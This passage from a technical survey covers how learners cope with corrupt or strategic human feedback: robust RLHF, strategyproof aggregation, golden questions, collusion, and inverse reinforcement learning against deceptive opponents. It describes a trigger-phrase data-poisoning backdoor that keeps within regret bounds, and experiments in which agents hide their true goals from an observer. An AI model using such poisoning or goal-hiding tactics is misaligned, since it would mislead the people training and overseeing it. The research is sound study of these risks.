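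K is also hard to choose. In another test, the attacker flipped 20% of the answers, and the researchers chose the K that kept the policy closest to the honest one. A designer under attack has no honest policy to compare with. Even with that comparison, the best K for plain Trim-K was zero in eight of nine runs. With the penalty, the best K was usually 32%, the largest value they tried. The K that works best is therefore not a good estimate of how many answers are false, though the theorem requires K to be at least that number.

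### Where the assumptions fail

All these guarantees require a limit on false answers that the designer can't determine from the data. Setting the limit high is safe, but it often makes the bounds too weak to be useful.

They also assume a linear model on fixed features. In a large language model, training changes the features. A flip still shifts the gradient, but the size and direction of the shift depend on what the model has learned so far, so a ranking of pairs by impact can become outdated during training. The argument about curvature also no longer applies. For such models, the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers poison the data and measure the result.

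Regret bounds can also hold while an attack succeeds. Casper and colleagues described an annotator who rewards harmful replies only when a trigger phrase appears. If the phrase occurs in one prompt in 10,000, it comes up 100 times in a million rounds. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, getting all of those rounds wrong adds at most 400 to the regret. This is much less than the 10,000 that the bound allows for ordinary learning, so a learner could meet the guarantee and still give harmful replies whenever the phrase appears.

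A corruption budget assumes that most answers are honest. This is reasonable when a few people in a large workforce are hostile, but much less so when supervisors have their own preferences about the result, because then they may all have a reason to distort their answers.

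## Supervisors who misreport to get the result they want

Suppose five people are choosing a top speed for a delivery robot, and their ideal speeds are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 kilometres an hour. If everyone reports honestly and the designer sets the speed to the average, the result is 3.6. But the person who wants 8 can report 30, which raises the average to (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 30) / 5 = 8.

If the designer takes the median instead, the result is 3, and it stays at 3 whether she reports 8, 30 or 3,000. She can move it only by reporting less than 3, which lowers it. The other four can't gain by lying either, because a false report either changes nothing or pushes the median further from the liar's ideal. This holds whenever people like a speed less the further it is from their ideal. The drawback is that the median doesn't depend on how far away the outliers are, so it would still be 3 if the fifth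 person's ideal were 80.

The median is harder to use when a choice involves several features that trade off. Suppose a chatbot can give reply A, which scores 0.5 for accuracy and 0.5 for brevity, or reply B, which scores 0.75 for accuracy and 0 for brevity. Three labellers report how much weight they put on each feature, and the designer takes the median of each weight separately. Dana's true weights are 2 for accuracy and 0.8 for brevity, so she prefers B by 1.5 to 1.4. One of the other labellers reports 1 for accuracy and 1 for brevity, and the other reports 1 and 0. If Dana is honest, the medians are 1 and 0.8, and the designer picks A. If she claims not to care about brevity, the median for brevity drops to 0 and the designer picks B. She gains by hiding that she likes brevity because the briefer reply is less accurate.

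### How one labeller can mislead RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for learning from comparisons. In its model, each of k labellers has her own reward function, a weighted sum of d known features. Each labeller judges n fixed pairs of behaviours, and her answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. An honest labeller answers according to her true weights, while a strategic one chooses false weights and answers according to those. The designer wants the policy with the highest average return across all the labellers.

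A learning method is strategyproof if, for every labeller i, every set of false weights and every possible set D of answers from the others,

J_i(honest answers, D) ≥ J_i(answers from false weights, D)

where J_i is the expected return of the final policy, measured by labeller i's true weights. If she can gain at most ε by lying, the method is ε-strategyproof. Unlike a corruption budget, this definition puts no limit on the number of false answers. It assumes instead that each labeller cares about the final policy and will be honest if lying doesn't pay.

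Existing methods let a labeller gain by misreporting. One method estimates every labeller's reward function and uses cautious estimates to pick the policy with the highest average reward. In a simplified version of the researchers' example, four labellers care only about accuracy and a fifth cares only about how often the chatbot mentions her product, each with a weight of 1. Reply A scores 10 for accuracy. Reply B scores 0 for accuracy, 0.1 for mentioning the product and 10 for length, which nobody cares about. If everyone is honest, A is worth 40 to the group and B is worth 0.1. If the fifth labeller claims to put a weight of 5 on length, B appears to be worth 50, and the method picks it. She gains 0.1, while the other four lose a total of 40.

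The supervisor can't state a weight of 5 on length directly, but she can fake it by picking the longer reply more consistently. If two replies differ by 1 in length, someone with a weight of 1 picks the longer one 73% of the time, while someone with a weight of 5 picks it more than 99% of the time. Collecting more of her choices makes the false estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

A different lie works against a method that protects the worst-off labeller. In the first pair of replies, one labeller might care only about accuracy while another puts a weight of 0.5 on each feature. If both answer honestly, the method picks reply A, which is worth 0.5 to each. If the first labeller pretends to dislike brevity as much as she likes accuracy, A appears to be worth nothing to her. The method then picks B to protect her, which is actually worth 0.75 to her.

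### The k-fold loss

In general, a better method can't remove the incentive to lie without giving up much quality. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that in the worst case any strategyproof method does at least k times worse than the best policy, however much data it has.

Their proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s about voting rules that turn voters' rankings into a single winner. If voters may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, which always picks the same voter's favourite. Under every other rule, a voter can sometimes get a better result by lying. For example, if the option with the most first-place votes wins, people whose favourite has no chance of winning do better by voting for their second choice.

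Kleine Buening and colleagues turned any such election into a learning problem. Each option becomes an action with its own feature. A labeller gives her favourite action a weight of 1, her second choice slightly less than 1, and all the others almost 0. The action the learning method picks wins the election. If the method is strategyproof, so is this voting rule, which must therefore either have a dictator or always choose between the same two options.

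Both kinds of method can choose very bad actions. Suppose there are five labellers, and the dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice, while her second choice is everyone else's favourite. The method picks her favourite, which is worth 1 in total, although her second choice is worth almost 5. If the method can only choose between two actions, all five labellers may consider both nearly worthless.

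Choosing at random doesn't obviously help. Suppose each labeller has a different favourite, but they all have the same second choice. Following a randomly chosen labeller yields a total utility of about 1, while the shared second choice would yield almost 5. The published proof that random methods also suffer the k-fold loss has a gap, because it assumes that every strategyproof lottery is a mixture of dictators and two-option rules. A rule that picks a labeller at random and then tosses a coin between her top two choices is also strategyproof, and in this example it picks the shared second choice half the time. But that rule fails if the shared option is much further down everyone's list and still worth nearly as much as their favourites, so the k-fold loss may well hold for random methods too.

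### The pessimistic median

The impossibility proof depends on mutually exclusive actions, where choosing one means giving up the features of all the others. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore assumed instead that the average feature values available to the learner form a hyperrectangle, or box, so that every combination of feature values is possible. In Dana's case, there would also be a policy with an accuracy of 0.75 and a brevity of 0.5. For any set of weights, the best policy then maximizes each feature with a positive weight and minimizes each feature with a negative one.

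This turns one complicated choice into d separate votes, each with two possible results decided by the sign of the median. A labeller who likes brevity has no reason to hide it, because getting more brevity no longer means giving up accuracy. Exaggerating doesn't change the sign of the median, and reporting the wrong sign can only push the result away from what she wants.

The learner doesn't see the weights, only noisy comparisons, so the researchers' algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has to allow for estimation errors:

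1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to each labeller's answers separately. This gives the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) of her weights.
2. Around each estimate, draw a region that contains the weights behind her answers with high probability. The region is wide for features on which her pairs hardly differed.
3. Take one candidate set of weights from each labeller's region and find the median for each feature. Doing this for all combinations gives a set of possible medians.
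4. For each policy, find the lowest return it would have under any of these medians.
5. Choose the policy whose lowest return is highest.

With high probability, a labeller can gain at most a constant times

κ √(d/n)

by lying, apart from logarithms. Here κ measures how well her comparisons cover all the policies that the learner might choose. With ten features and 1,000 answers from each labeller, the square root is 0.1, and with 100,000 answers it is 0.01. Usual guarantees for fixed datasets need coverage only of the best policy, but a lie could lead the learner to any policy, so this one needs coverage of them all.

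Labellers still have some incentive to lie because errors can hide the sign of a small weight. A labeller who slightly favours brevity might exaggerate her preference so that the learner doesn't conclude that she dislikes brevity. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that such exaggeration doesn't weaken their bound on the policy's quality, since it only makes the correct sign clearer.

That bound limits how far the policy's average return can fall below the best possible. Ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage, it is

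√(d/k) + k √(d/n)

The √(d/k) term covers the difference between the median and the average of the labellers' weights, and the rest covers estimation errors. With 100 labellers (k) and ten features (d), √(d/k) is about 0.32. To bring the estimation part down to 0.1, each labeller would have to answer 10 million questions.

The researchers conclude that the policy approaches the best one as the numbers of labellers and answers increase. But their proof assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight as more labellers join, which is true for symmetric opinions but not skewed ones. Suppose 60% of labellers put a weight of −1 on a feature and 40% put a weight of 3 on it. The average weight is 0.6, so the best policy maximises the feature, but the median is −1, so the algorithm minimises it, however many labellers there are. The robot example has the same gap between median and average,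 there between 3 and 3.6.

### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found other strategyproof rules by looking at the choices a model makes in use. They also assumed that preferences are weighted sums of features, but they left out the problem of estimating the weights. In their setting, a deployed model faces a known mix of questions, each with two possible replies. They define the model's impact as the average over these questions of

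(features of reply 1 − features of reply 2) × (probability of reply 1 − ½)

A person's benefit, compared with a model that tosses a coin, is the sum of the impact's entries, each multiplied by her weight for that feature.

Under a rule called voting by issues, people vote separately on each question, and extra votes for a reply never make the model less likely to give it. For example, if 70% of people prefer the shorter reply, the model could give it 70% of the time. A person's benefits add up over the questions, so she can't gain by voting against the reply she prefers. The separate votes serve the same purpose as the box in the algorithm of Kleine Buening and colleagues.

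Matching probabilities to vote shares has the same average effect as a random dictatorship, which picks a person by lottery and answers as that person would. A single model can reproduce this average effect, exactly in most cases and to any desired accuracy in the rest, so designers don't need to run the lottery or keep a separate model for each person.

The rule can still lead to large losses. Suppose four people slightly prefer reply A, by 1 each, and one person prefers B by 100. B is better by 96 in total, but the lottery picks A 80% of the time. Compared with a coin toss, always giving B would leave the group 48 better off, while the lottery leaves it 28.8 worse off. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss has no limit, because the lottery's odds depend only on how many people prefer each reply, not on how much they care.

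They also applied these rules to preferences estimated from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. The random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible total, because no small group in these data strongly opposed what the majority weakly preferred. But some of the 2,387 people who had judged chatbot replies would have been better off with a coin toss. None of the people in these data were trying to influence a model, so the results show how much is lost by using strategyproof rules, but not how often people lie.

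Ordinary RLHF can be strategyproof in this setting. If labellers always pick the reply they prefer, and the questions in training match those in use, a reward model fitted to everyone's pooled answers has the same average effect as voting by issues. A labeller who already picks her favourite every time can't exaggerate any further. This result is compatible with the examples of Kleine Buening and colleagues, because their learner estimates how strongly each labeller feels and then looks for the single best policy. The model of Wojtowicz and colleagues only chooses between two replies, at random, with the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Real RLHF trains a policy to score as well as it can across countless possible replies, so the result gives only limited reassurance.

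### Rewarding accuracy

When a question has a right answer that comes to light later, the designer can give more influence to people who turn out to be accurate. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider drivers who report whether a road is congested. Each reports a probability, and the platform fine-tunes a language model on the weighted average. Road sensors later show what happened, and the platform multiplies each worker's weight by

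1 − α × (report − outcome)²

averaged over the questions in that round. The outcome is 1 or 0, and α controls how fast the weights change.

Workers in this model want as much weight as possible, and the squared error makes honesty the best way to get it. If a worker believes that the road is congested with probability p and reports q, she expects an error of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

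If a worker believes an outcome has probability p and reports q, her expected squared error is smallest when q equals p. Other rules that look reasonable reward exaggeration. Suppose a worker gets a weight of 1 if her report is within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If she believes 0.6, her expected weight is 0.3 when she reports 0.6 and 0.6 when she reports 0.8. Hedge, a standard method that multiplies weights by e^(−η × squared error), can also reward exaggeration. With η at 1, a worker who believes 0.7 maximizes her expected weight by reporting about 0.81.

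Hao and Duan also compared their rule with the median and with methods in the style of Dawid and Skene. The median can't give full weight to the most accurate worker, so it can lose something in every round even if everyone is honest. Methods that estimate reliability from agreement reward people for copying the majority. Under the new rule, the platform's total squared error over T rounds exceeds that of the best of N workers by at most

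3 √(T ln N / 2)

With 50 workers and 10,000 rounds, this is about 420, or 0.042 per round. If the sensors are wrong with probability ε, a worker's best report differs from her true belief by at most ε.

Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real labellers care about the final policy and not just their own weight. Such a worker could report accurately until she has most of the weight, and then lie. In the example with 10,000 rounds, α is about 0.019, so she could be completely wrong in about 37 rounds before losing half of her weight. But the error bound holds whatever she reports. If one other worker is accurate and honest throughout, the platform's total error exceeds that worker's by at most 420. The larger problem is that nobody can later check whether a joke was funny or a reply was kind.

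Payments can discourage misreporting about matters of taste. The best-known rule is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each person for the loss her report causes to everyone else. Suppose Ana would pay $4 for a formal chatbot, while Ben and Cem would pay $2 and $3 for a casual one. If everyone is honest, the casual version wins by $5 to $4. If Ana claims $6, the formal version wins, but she pays the $5 that the others lose for something worth $4 to her, so she ends up $1 worse off.

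VCG-style rules don't require the designer to know anyone's preferences in advance, but people must be able to value the result in money and must agree to pay. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers these rules for fine-tuning, and *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) extends them to allocating resources when people give comparisons instead of exact values. The survey also describes older methods that work without a known correct answer by paying people according to how their answers relate to other people's. In the simplest of these, two labellers earn a bonus when they agree, so they could earn every bonus by always choosing the option on the left.

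### Golden questions

Most paid annotators probably care little about the final model and would like to finish sooner. A company can discourage careless work with checks like those described earlier, often called golden questions, and a bonus for anyone who gets enough of them right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyzes such a bonus. In one version of its model, an annotator answers carefully with probability θ and tosses a coin otherwise. She chooses θ, and the company sees only her answers.

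If θ were fixed above the pass mark, the chance of failing a careful annotator by mistake would fall exponentially with the number of questions, n. But an annotator who knows she will almost certainly pass reduces her effort until she is close to the pass mark, where luck still matters. The uncertainty about who gets the bonus therefore falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). That expression is 0.047 for a hundred questions and 0.0033 for ten thousand, so a hundred times as many questions reduce the uncertainty only about fourteenfold.

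The researchers recommend using a few tens of golden questions, up to a hundred, that have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. They chose comparisons on which an existing reward model had the highest confidence. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choices matched people's on more than 90% of the tenth with the highest confidence. In a test with 90 annotators, those who got all the golden questions right were also more accurate on the rest of the work. The accuracy gap between those who passed and those who didn't was larger for golden questions than for obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". This fits the earlier Bayes calculation, in which a check gives no information about a liar who recognises it.

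This selection method works better against lazy labellers than strategic ones. The golden questions are the ones with the most obvious answers, so a strategic labeller can answer every obvious question correctly and lie only where reasonable people disagree. The designer also has to trust the reward model that picks the questions. If labellers who lied earlier have corrupted that model, the company may pay for their false answers unless experts check the questions first.

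For matters of taste, an annotator may disagree with an expert and still be careful. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes judging each annotator by whether her own answers are consistent. With a single bonus for passing, the company's loss from not seeing effort directly shrinks as 1/√(n log n), as in the golden-question model. If pay instead rises steadily with measured quality, the loss shrinks as 1/n, the best possible rate. The researchers explicitly assume that annotators have no bad intentions. An annotator who reverses every answer would escape notice, as she would with the repeated items that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, and under this scheme she would also collect the full bonus.

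### Sabotage and collusion

A bonus can't deter someone who has a strong enough reason to want the system to fail. If an annotator would lose $20 for being caught lying and has a 50% chance of being caught, lying costs her $10 on average. That may be enough to stop her from lying to save an hour's work, but not if a rival company has offered her $1,000 to spoil the model. VCG has the same weakness, since a saboteur with enough money can pay for the damage.

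A strategyproof rule removes a hostile supervisor's reason to lie about her preferences, but she may honestly prefer the worst outcome. Some of these rules still limit the harm she can do, because they give each person little influence. If four people report speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4, a hostile fifth can only set the median somewhere from 2 to 3. If three of the five were hostile, they could together choose any speed they liked.

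Colluding labellers are a problem even if none of them is hostile. The definition of Kleine Buening and colleagues compares honesty with a lie by one person while everyone else's answers stay the same. For a single number such as a speed, the median also resists groups, as Hao and Duan note. With several features, it doesn't. Suppose a policy can set accuracy and brevity anywhere between −1 and 1, and three labellers have these weights:

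| Labeller | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | −1 |
| Ben | −1 | 5 |
| Cem | −10 | −10 |

Both medians are −1, so the learner sets both features to −1. Ana and Ben each get −4, and Cem gets 20. Neither Ana nor Ben can gain by lying alone. But if Ana pretends to like brevity and Ben pretends to like accuracy, both medians become positive and the learner sets both features to 1. Ana and Ben then get 4 each, Cem gets −20, and the total falls from 12 to −12. The same trade also benefits Ana and Ben under a random dictatorship, because each gives up a vote they hardly care about in return for one that matters to them.

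One person with two accounts could do what Ana and Ben did without anyone else's agreement. Golden questions are also open to collusion. If a company gives everyone the same few questions, annotators can find them by comparing their work and looking for items they have in common.

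## Learners that infer an opponent's goals

A learner can also try to work out what a supervisor wants and interpret her behaviour accordingly. The robot in Duan's grasping game never did this. If a robot knew that the technician in the mug example wanted to keep her job, it could treat the clips she rejects as the good ones.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. It usually assumes that the person acts close to optimally for her true goal and isn't trying to influence what the observer concludes.

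A hostile person has good reason to break the second assumption, so Zhang and colleagues included hostility in their model. In non-cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an attacker and a defender play a game over several rounds. The defender knows the attacker's possible goals but not which one is real. Both sides act at the same time, then see each other's actions and the new situation. Whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses, but neither sees the score during play. The defender therefore has to infer the goal while defending against it. The assumption that the two sides are opposed also determines the sign, which a supervisor's answers alone can't do.

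### Why hide a goal?

In one of their examples, a thief and a guard each go to a museum or a gallery in every round. The museum is worth θ to the thief and the gallery 1 − θ. He gets the full value of the building he visits if the guard is at the other one, and half if she is there too. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3, and they play two rounds.

The guard can use Bayes' rule to update her belief b about the thief's goal after seeing his action a in situation s:

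b′(θ) = π(a | s, θ) b(θ) / Σ π(a | s, θ′) b(θ′)

Here π(a | s, θ) is the chance that a thief with goal θ would take that action, and the sum covers all possible goals. If thieves who prefer the museum go there first 90% of the time, and the others do so 10% of the time, seeing him go there first raises her belief that he prefers it from 0.5 to 0.9. If both kinds of thief choose by tossing a coin, her belief stays at 0.5. Similarly, when a dishonest supervisor recognised a check and answered it like an honest one, the answer did not help to tell them apart.

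Suppose the thief prefers the museum, so θ is 2/3. A guard who relies on old records, from when the thief preferred the gallery, goes to the gallery in both rounds, and the thief takes 4/3 in total. Zhang and colleagues compared this guard with one who tosses a coin in the first round. Against the second guard, the thief goes to the museum in the first round and gets 1/2 on average. The guard then infers his preference and defends the museum, so he gets only 1/3 in the second round, for a total of 5/6.

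But the thief can beat this second guard by going to the gallery first. He earns only 1/4 on average in that round, but she then defends the gallery and he takes the full 2/3 from the museum, for a total of 11/12. The guard therefore shouldn't fully trust his first visit. Her best strategy is to toss a coin in the first round and then defend the building he visited with probability 7/8. Both of his plans then earn 7/8, and he can't do better. The thief's own best strategy is to toss a coin in the first round, whichever building he prefers. He gives up 1/8 in the first round and gains 1/6 in the second, compared with the thief who went straight to the museum and met the guard there in the second round.

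### Solving the game

The value of the game depends only on the current situation and the defender's belief. An algorithm can therefore treat each round separately, adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the remaining rounds, which includes what the attacker loses by revealing his goal. Repeating this calculation brings any initial guess closer to the true value. There are infinitely many beliefs, so Zhang and colleagues calculate the value for a selection of them, using a linear program for each. They estimate the values in between and add more beliefs in stages.

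This gives the attacker's strategy but not the defender's. To update her belief, the defender would need to know how each kind of attacker behaves, and a real attacker won't reveal that. So she solves a second game, called the dual game, in which the attacker chooses his own goal at the start and receives a payoff that depends on it. She keeps one number for each possible goal and updates the numbers from the actions she sees. Her strategy in the dual game is also the right one in the original game.

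The guard's 7/8 rule works even if the guard doesn't know the thief's habits. After a first visit to the museum, the thief's expected total is 7/8 whether he prefers the museum or the gallery. A thief who prefers the museum has earned 1/2 on average and can expect another 3/8, while one who prefers the gallery has earned 1/4 on average and can expect another 5/8.

For their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues generated 20 computer networks of each size from 6 to 10 nodes. The attacker had one of ten possible goals and moved through a network by using exploits. Each exploit had an 80% chance of success unless the defender blocked it in that round. One defender used the new method. The other used a fixed strategy against a goal inferred from earlier attacks, which was generally not the current goal. The attacker earned less against the new method. The researchers believe this is because an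 attacker "can only deceive for so long" before having to pursue the real goal.

The comparison was easy to win, since the second defender had the wrong goal and could not correct it. It shows that updating a belief during play is useful, but not how much the defender gains by expecting deception. To measure that, the researchers would have needed a defender who updates her belief but assumes no action is meant to deceive her, like the guard who lost 11/12 instead of 7/8. The games were also small, with at most 64 possible states, and the defender knew the rules and the full list of goals.

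### Faster inference, cheap deception

Newer methods infer goals faster and with neural networks, but not necessarily from opponents who hide them. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) simulates a target that tries to infer the goal of a radar chasing it. After each observation, the method compares the radar's real movement with one sampled from a controller that pursues the goal inferred so far. It adjusts the inferred goal so that the real movement scores higher and the sampled one lower, then discards the observation.

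Ghanem and colleagues tested the method by running a radar on the inferred goal and scoring it by the true one. Its average score was 925, against 423 for the best of three older methods, which learned from whole batches of observations. The average includes the early stages of training, so it partly reflects how quickly each method learned. The real radar always pursued its true goal and never disguised it. The method also needs a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of parameters, so the researchers used only small networks.

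An opponent who does try to mislead such methods may not have to give up much. Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, simulated a network of five agents, one real and four decoys. An observer used inverse reinforcement learning to guess which was real. To mislead the observer, the network chose its behaviour to maximise

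reward + β × (squared difference from its best undisguised behaviour)

An observer using a neural network identified the real agent in all 100 runs when β was 0.3 or below, but in none when β was 0.4. Over three kinds of deception, the agents together kept at least 98% of their best possible reward. They lost so little partly because the decoys' rewards were only 1% of the real agent's, so the decoys could behave oddly with almost no effect on the total. Stronger deception didn't always work better. When β was 0.9, the observer found the real agent in 42 runs, about twice as often as by guessing.

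### Learning from what a teacher leaves out

A teacher's choice of examples can also reveal what she is trying to teach. In the experiments of Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, a teacher looks at a batch of 20 correct examples and picks one for the learner. An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters to fit that example. A teacher-aware learner also assumes that the chance of her picking an example is proportional to

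e^(β × usefulness)

where usefulness measures how much closer the example would bring the learner to the right parameters. The learner then favours parameters that would explain her choice. If η is the learning rate and g(x) is the gradient for example x, the update is

new parameters = old parameters − η g(chosen) − 2βη² (g(chosen) − average g)

The average covers the whole batch and gives more weight to the examples the teacher was more likely to pick. The last term therefore moves the learner in the direction that distinguishes the chosen example from the rest.

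With a cooperative teacher, this learner improved much faster than an ordinary one on tasks such as classifying images, simplifying equations and inferring rewards on a grid. It did so even when it saw only one of the rejected examples. Some of the gain may come from larger steps, though. All the learners used a learning rate of 0.001, and at a typical β of 10,000, the last term's coefficient is 20 times that of the ordinary step.

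The researchers then made the teacher adversarial by having her pick the least useful example in each batch. The ordinary learner barely improved, but the teacher-aware learner kept learning once the researchers made β negative. This works for the same reason as reversing a known liar's answers, and it also requires knowing the teacher's motive, which the researchers supplied by setting the sign of β themselves. This teacher was also much less dangerous than a supervisor who lies, because all her examples were correct, she couldn't choose what was in the batch, and the learner could see examples she had rejected.

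In another experiment, 20 students taught both kinds of learner which squares on a grid were good or bad. At each step, a student picked the most helpful of ten arrows, each showing the right direction to move from one square. The teacher-aware learner did better with these human teachers on every measure, though not as well as with a machine teacher. But when a program picked the arrows at random, the teacher-aware learner lost its advantage and its results varied much more. Larger steps alone therefore probably don't explain the gain with human teachers. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the learner over-interprets random examples because it treats them as chosen for a purpose.

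### When the robot is wrong about the person

An example in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows how over-interpretation works. A robot watches someone walk to a destination and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. The pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, an ordinary walker is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher takes the grass to show that it's allowed. The table adds someone who picks a route at random and someone who wants to mislead the robot. The robot starts with a 50% belief that the grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement.

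| Person the robot expects | Chance of taking the pavement if grass is allowed | Chance of taking the pavement if grass is forbidden | Robot's belief that grass is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walker | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ordinary walker | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Teacher | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Deceiver | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A robot that expects a teacher becomes certain about the grass even if the person is walking at random, and is then wrong half the time. If the person is a deceiver, the robot is always wrong. A robot that expects a deceiver learns the truth from a deceiver's single walk, but concludes the opposite of the truth when the person is a teacher. A robot with a more detailed model of the person learns more from the same behaviour when the model is right, but is misled more when the model is wrong.

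Milli and Dragan proved that when both sides want the same result, mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher is at least as bad as the reverse. Let U be the result that a person and a robot achieve together. Then

U(teacher, robot expecting an ordinary person) ≥ U(ordinary person, same robot) ≥ U(ordinary person, robot expecting a teacher)

The first step holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with that robot as an ordinary person does. The second holds because the robot's behaviour is the best response to an ordinary person. The proof depends on the shared goal, so a designer can't use it to judge which mistake is worse when the supervisor may be hostile.

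They also used data from 60 people who had walked through grids of safe and dangerous tiles. Some only collected points, while others knew that a learner would see their path and that the learner's points would count towards their pay. Surprisingly, even with the people who were trying to teach, the robot that expected ordinary behaviour inferred the dangerous tiles at least as accurately as the robot that expected teaching. One reason may be that only 70% of those people fitted the model of a teacher better than that of an ordinary walker. In simulations with that mixture, the robot expecting teachers fell to 90% accuracy, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because the robot expecting teachers was still more accurate in the simulations.

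A model that predicts people's behaviour better can be worse for inferring their goals. Milli and Dragan constructed a case with two possible goals and nine demonstrations, three of them ambiguous. One model predicts the demonstrations better overall but treats the ambiguous ones as equally likely under either goal, so it assigns the correct goals for all nine a joint probability of 1/8. The other model badly underestimates how common one of the clear demonstrations is, but this doesn't affect the inference because that demonstration still reveals the goal. It favours the more likely goal for the ambiguous ones, and its joint probability is higher, at 4/27, or about 0.15. A designer who chooses a model of her supervisors by how well it predicts their clicks could choose the wrong one.

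A learner can be wrong about more than a person's motives. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrong assumptions about the person did far more harm than her irrationality. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because she can't see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes she can see both concludes that the larger one isn't much better.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers a robot that is wrong about which options a person had. In the worst case, the person's choice looks like the worst option for her true goal, so the robot moves towards the opposite goal. A teacher-aware learner can make this error because it draws conclusions from the examples the teacher rejected. If a data vendor had already removed the best examples from the batch, the learner could wrongly conclude that the teacher had rejected them.

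In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) showed that an adversary can construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. A designer with careless supervisors can therefore expect a more accurate model of them to yield a more accurate reward. A hostile supervisor who understands the learner could look for the biases that those assumptions rule out.

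## Simulated supervisors in control tasks: filtering, down-weighting and reversing answers

Most experiments on control tasks replace the human supervisor with a program. To measure how much a wrong model of the supervisor worsens the learner's performance, researchers need to know how often the supervisor is wrong, and they rarely know this about a real person. The program answers the learner's questions using the task's true reward, but deliberately gets some of them wrong. Researchers can then score the trained policy with the same reward. The program also answers thousands of questions almost instantly, which makes it practical to repeat each experiment many times at several error rates.

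Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, introduced a widely used set of these programs for preference comparisons. It has six simulated teachers:

- Oracle always picks the clip with the higher total reward.
- Stoc follows the Bradley-Terry model, so it errs mostly when the two clips are close.
- Mistake answers like Oracle but flips 10% of its answers.
- Skip refuses to answer if neither clip earns much reward.
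- Equal declares a tie if the rewards are close.
- Myopic gives more weight to the end of a clip. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the next, so an event 20 steps before the end counts 12% as much as one at the end.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, including PEBBLE, which explores on its own before asking any questions and rescores its past experience whenever the reward model changes. Both algorithms did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, the teachers that can give wrong answers. Xie, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, put the loss in performance on this benchmark at up to 20% when 10% of answers are wrong. None of the six teachers is hostile, and Lee and colleagues mention malicious users only in a closing note on possible harms.

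Real people also have habits that simulated supervisors lack. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies in which people rewarded a learner more readily than they punished it, and became bored when it kept asking questions. It warns that results from simulated advisers may not carry over if real advisers differ in accuracy or engagement. In the paper's own trial with 20 people, those who suggested actions gave more accurate advice and kept helping for longer than those who judged actions the learner had already taken.

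### Trainers whose reliability the learner knows

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, studied a learner that plays a simple video game while a trainer sometimes labels its moves "right" or "wrong". The learner assumes that each label is correct with probability C, which they call the trainer's consistency. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for a move minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the move is the best one is

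C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

After two net approvals of a move, a learner that assumes C = 0.9 gives the move a 98.8% probability of being right (0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01)). If the trainer reverses her labels, she approves of bad moves, and the learner gives a bad move that same 98.8%. A learner that assumed C = 0.1 would correctly give the bad move only 1.2%. At C = 0.5 the probability is always 50%, so her feedback has no effect.

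The learner also gets points from the game. It combines these with the supervisor's feedback by multiplying the probabilities that the two sources give to each move. Suppose there are two moves, and the learner's own experience gives the first a 10% chance of being the best. After two net approvals of that move, with C at 0.9, the products are 0.1 × 0.81 for the first move and 0.9 × 0.01 for the second. The learner now picks the first move 90% of the time, even if both approvals were false and its experience was correct.

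The experiments used small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. When only 55% of labels were correct and the learner knew the figure, it did about as well as one without a trainer, while methods that converted the labels into rewards sometimes did much worse. When 80% were correct and the learner assumed 55%, the labels hardly helped. Assuming 100% sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C, the share of correct labels, can lead to a worse final policy, so they recommend overestimating it by as little as possible. This advice is reasonable for a careless trainer, but if a trainer is right only 20% of the time, any estimate above 50% makes the learner follow her errors. They tested no trainer who was wrong more often than right, and left estimating C during learning to later work.

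### Estimating reliability during learning

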